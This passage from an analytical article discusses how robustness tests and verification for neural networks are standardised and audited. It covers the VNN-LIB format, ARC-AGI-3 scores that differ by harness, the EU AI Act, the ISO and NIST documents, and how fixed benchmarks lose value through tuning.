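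Finally, the old format had no semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question. Without one, nobody could prove that a verifier answered the question in the file. Adding semantics is difficult because the answer also depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics either and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must define, including its number types and the function that each network file computes. They then define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a new version of ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB.

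This solves the problem for VNN-LIB but not for ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of ONNX had not announced a release date by 2026. Until that semantics exists, a "float32" query has a precise form, but the meaning of the network it refers to is defined partly informally. Roy and colleagues checked their definitions with Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This shows that the definitions are consistent, but not that any verifier follows them.

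The new format spread faster among benchmark files than among tools. Every benchmark in the 2026 competition's main track came in both the old and new formats, and tools could fall back on the old one when they didn't recognise something in the new one. Four of the six benchmarks in a second track came only in the new format, and just six of the 13 tools have a score in that track.

### One model, two scores on the same day

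Scores for large AI models can also be hard to compare. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

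The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the harness accounts for most of the difference in scores.

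| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had criticised the generic harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI's own products do neither. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the claim that these features matter.

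ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as a way to compare models under equal conditions, and the other harness as a way to measure what a model can do with its developer's tools. It now plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

The labels are necessary because the scores are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a thirteenfold improvement, but the improvement on the Standard harness alone was about eightfold.

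The better set-up for a safety test is often the one that brings out the model's full ability. In a test for dangerous abilities, a harness that discards the model's reasoning can understate the danger, just as a weak attack can understate an image classifier's vulnerability. The model may appear incapable in the test but succeed for a user with better software.

### What formal standards and laws ask for

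Official documents mostly standardise the process of testing and leave the numbers to developers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples, but the article does not specify which attacks to test against, which input region to verify or what result counts as a pass. Much of this detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2026 the EU delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission had given the lateness of the standards as one reason for a delay.

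The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and contains no requirements. Part 2 (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. The developer still has to decide which input region matters and what result is good enough. A second series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers the testing of AI systems more generally and builds on existing software testing standards.

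In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations that follow it measure and document risks, but it does not prescribe a particular test. NIST also publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning. Shared terms are useful because "complete" and "robust accuracy" have different meanings in different papers.

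Aviation regulators have long certified software by how its developers built and checked it. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, extends this approach to machine learning under the name "learning assurance", which covers the data and training as well as the finished model. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, about developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning.

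One competition benchmark shows what aviation specifications can look like. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-parts company, supplied networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical component will last. One type of property limits how much the estimate may change when some sensor readings vary by 5 to 40%. Another requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Engineers can base such ranges on what they know about the component, so a standard property makes more sense here than for photographs.

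None of these documents sets a minimum robust or certified accuracy. This makes them flexible, but two companies could follow the same document and test their models at very different strengths.

### Tests that lose their value

Developers can tune their tools for a test they know in advance. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, has a separate competition version, and its developers ask people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results. NNV adapts its approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without any tuning. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well each team configured its tool, and a new user may not get the same performance. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning as a goal for future competitions.

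A fixed test can become misleading even if nobody sets out to cheat. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer tries 20 faulty versions and keeps any that pass. If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The test still has only a 5% error rate for any single model, but the developer will probably end up with a faulty model that passed.

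Attackers can also find out which attack the standard requires developers to withstand, then use a different one. The 2018 defence that had learned to resist only a weak attack would have looked strong if that attack had been the standard test.

The choice of test questions can also hide errors in the verifiers. *SoundnessBench* notes that in 2023 the verifier Marabou reported that every property in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark held. Other tools had little chance of contradicting this result because the benchmark leaves out almost every image that PGD can break. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. By contrast, the developers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, so that false proofs could be detected.

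Early standards also affect what researchers choose to test. A database system in one benchmark originally used one network to select which of several others to run. The verifiers could not easily handle this, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace them all. In another benchmark, the old version of VNN-LIB could not express a property that compared a controller's output with its input, so the developers added the inputs to the network's outputs. Both workarounds are reasonable, but a proof about the altered network may not apply to the original system.

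The strongest objection to standardising methods now is that they become outdated. Kohli and colleagues wanted some standardisation, but expected tests "well-adapted to the AI model" to become harder to design as models grow more complex. A regulation that required a specific attack or verifier from 2019 would now be requiring an outdated one. File formats can become outdated too, but replacing VNN-LIB 1.0 was manageable because the old and new files could exist side by side.

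Finally, someone has to choose the tests. In the competition, the participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. This doesn't show that the ranking is unfair, but if tests for a legal pass mark were chosen the same way, companies would be helping to choose the tests they had to pass.

### New questions and secret questions

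One reply is to change the questions regularly. VNN-COMP asks people who propose benchmarks to supply a program that generates new questions from a random seed. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to lock their tools' settings before the organisers published the final questions. In the example with 20 faulty versions, a fresh set of questions would have a 95% chance of catching the version that passed by luck.

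New questions help less if everything else stays the same. Most seeds choose new images or regions for the same networks, so a team can still tune its tool to those networks. If the program removes every question that PGD can answer, each new set will lack the same kind of question. A model trained to resist one kind of attack will also resist it on new images, but may not resist other kinds.

Another option is to keep test questions secret. *SoundnessBench* contains hidden counterexamples that its developers can keep from other teams. It also includes a similar number of ordinary questions, so that a tool cannot do well by reporting every property as false. This works well for finding bugs, even in the developers' own verifier. But secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking its quality, and some of the people who hold the answers also compete. Publishing the questions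 after each round and writing new ones would solve part of the problem but require more work every year.

Keeping test questions secret is particularly hard with large AI models. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could in principle record the questions a tester sends, so the tester has to rely on a contract or run the model elsewhere. ARC Prize calls the test set it used for Astra "semi-private".

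### A minimum test and an open search

A standard can set a minimum test without claiming that passing it is enough, as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack. Once a model has passed, skilled testers would look for weaknesses specific to that model, without following a fixed method.

This arrangement deals with the main weakness of a fixed attack, because a developer cannot tune a model to a search that nobody has designed yet. However, a good adaptive attack takes expertise, and two teams may reach different results. The open search may find nothing only because the team was inexperienced or had too little time. A company that chooses and pays its own testers has a reason to prefer a team that finds nothing.

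But the results of an open search can follow a standard even if the search does not. Anyone can check a counterexample or a written proof, however strange the method that produced it. A standard for results defines what counts as evidence and leaves researchers free to improve their methods. We think this is the most promising kind of standard at present, and the 2026 rules for counterexamples are a good start.

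A failed search leaves no such evidence, so the standard has to cover reporting. A report would need to name the attack, its budget, the input region and the exact version of the model. For a verifier, it would also need the time limit and the number of questions left unanswered. Roy and colleagues note that researchers sometimes omit even the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB they used. Standard reporting doesn't make a weak test stronger, but it lets readers see the weakness, as ARC Prize's labels do for harnesses.

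Reporting alone would probably not be enough for a regulator, who has to accept or reject a system, because even a fully reported test may be too poor to justify approval. For high-risk uses, the regulator would also need to require a minimum test and an open search.

### Which methods an auditor could use

Audit duties such as those in Illinois SB 315 make this a practical question. Even without a standard attack or an official verifier, an auditor could already, for example, rerun the developer's tests with new random seeds, replay every reported counterexample to check that the latest version no longer fails on it, and hire a separate team for an open-ended search for other failures.

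For a small network, such as an aircraft controller, the auditor could also run two independent verifiers and compare their answers. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because both tools may ignore the rounding in the deployed program.

Verification is not yet a realistic way to audit a large language model, because current proofs cover only parts of models such as GPT-2. An auditor would have to rely mainly on sampling and adversarial testing. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under test conditions is at most 0.1%. Gradient-based search also requires the model's weights, which many companies do not release. Limited access to the model may therefore restrict an audit more than the lack of a standard method.
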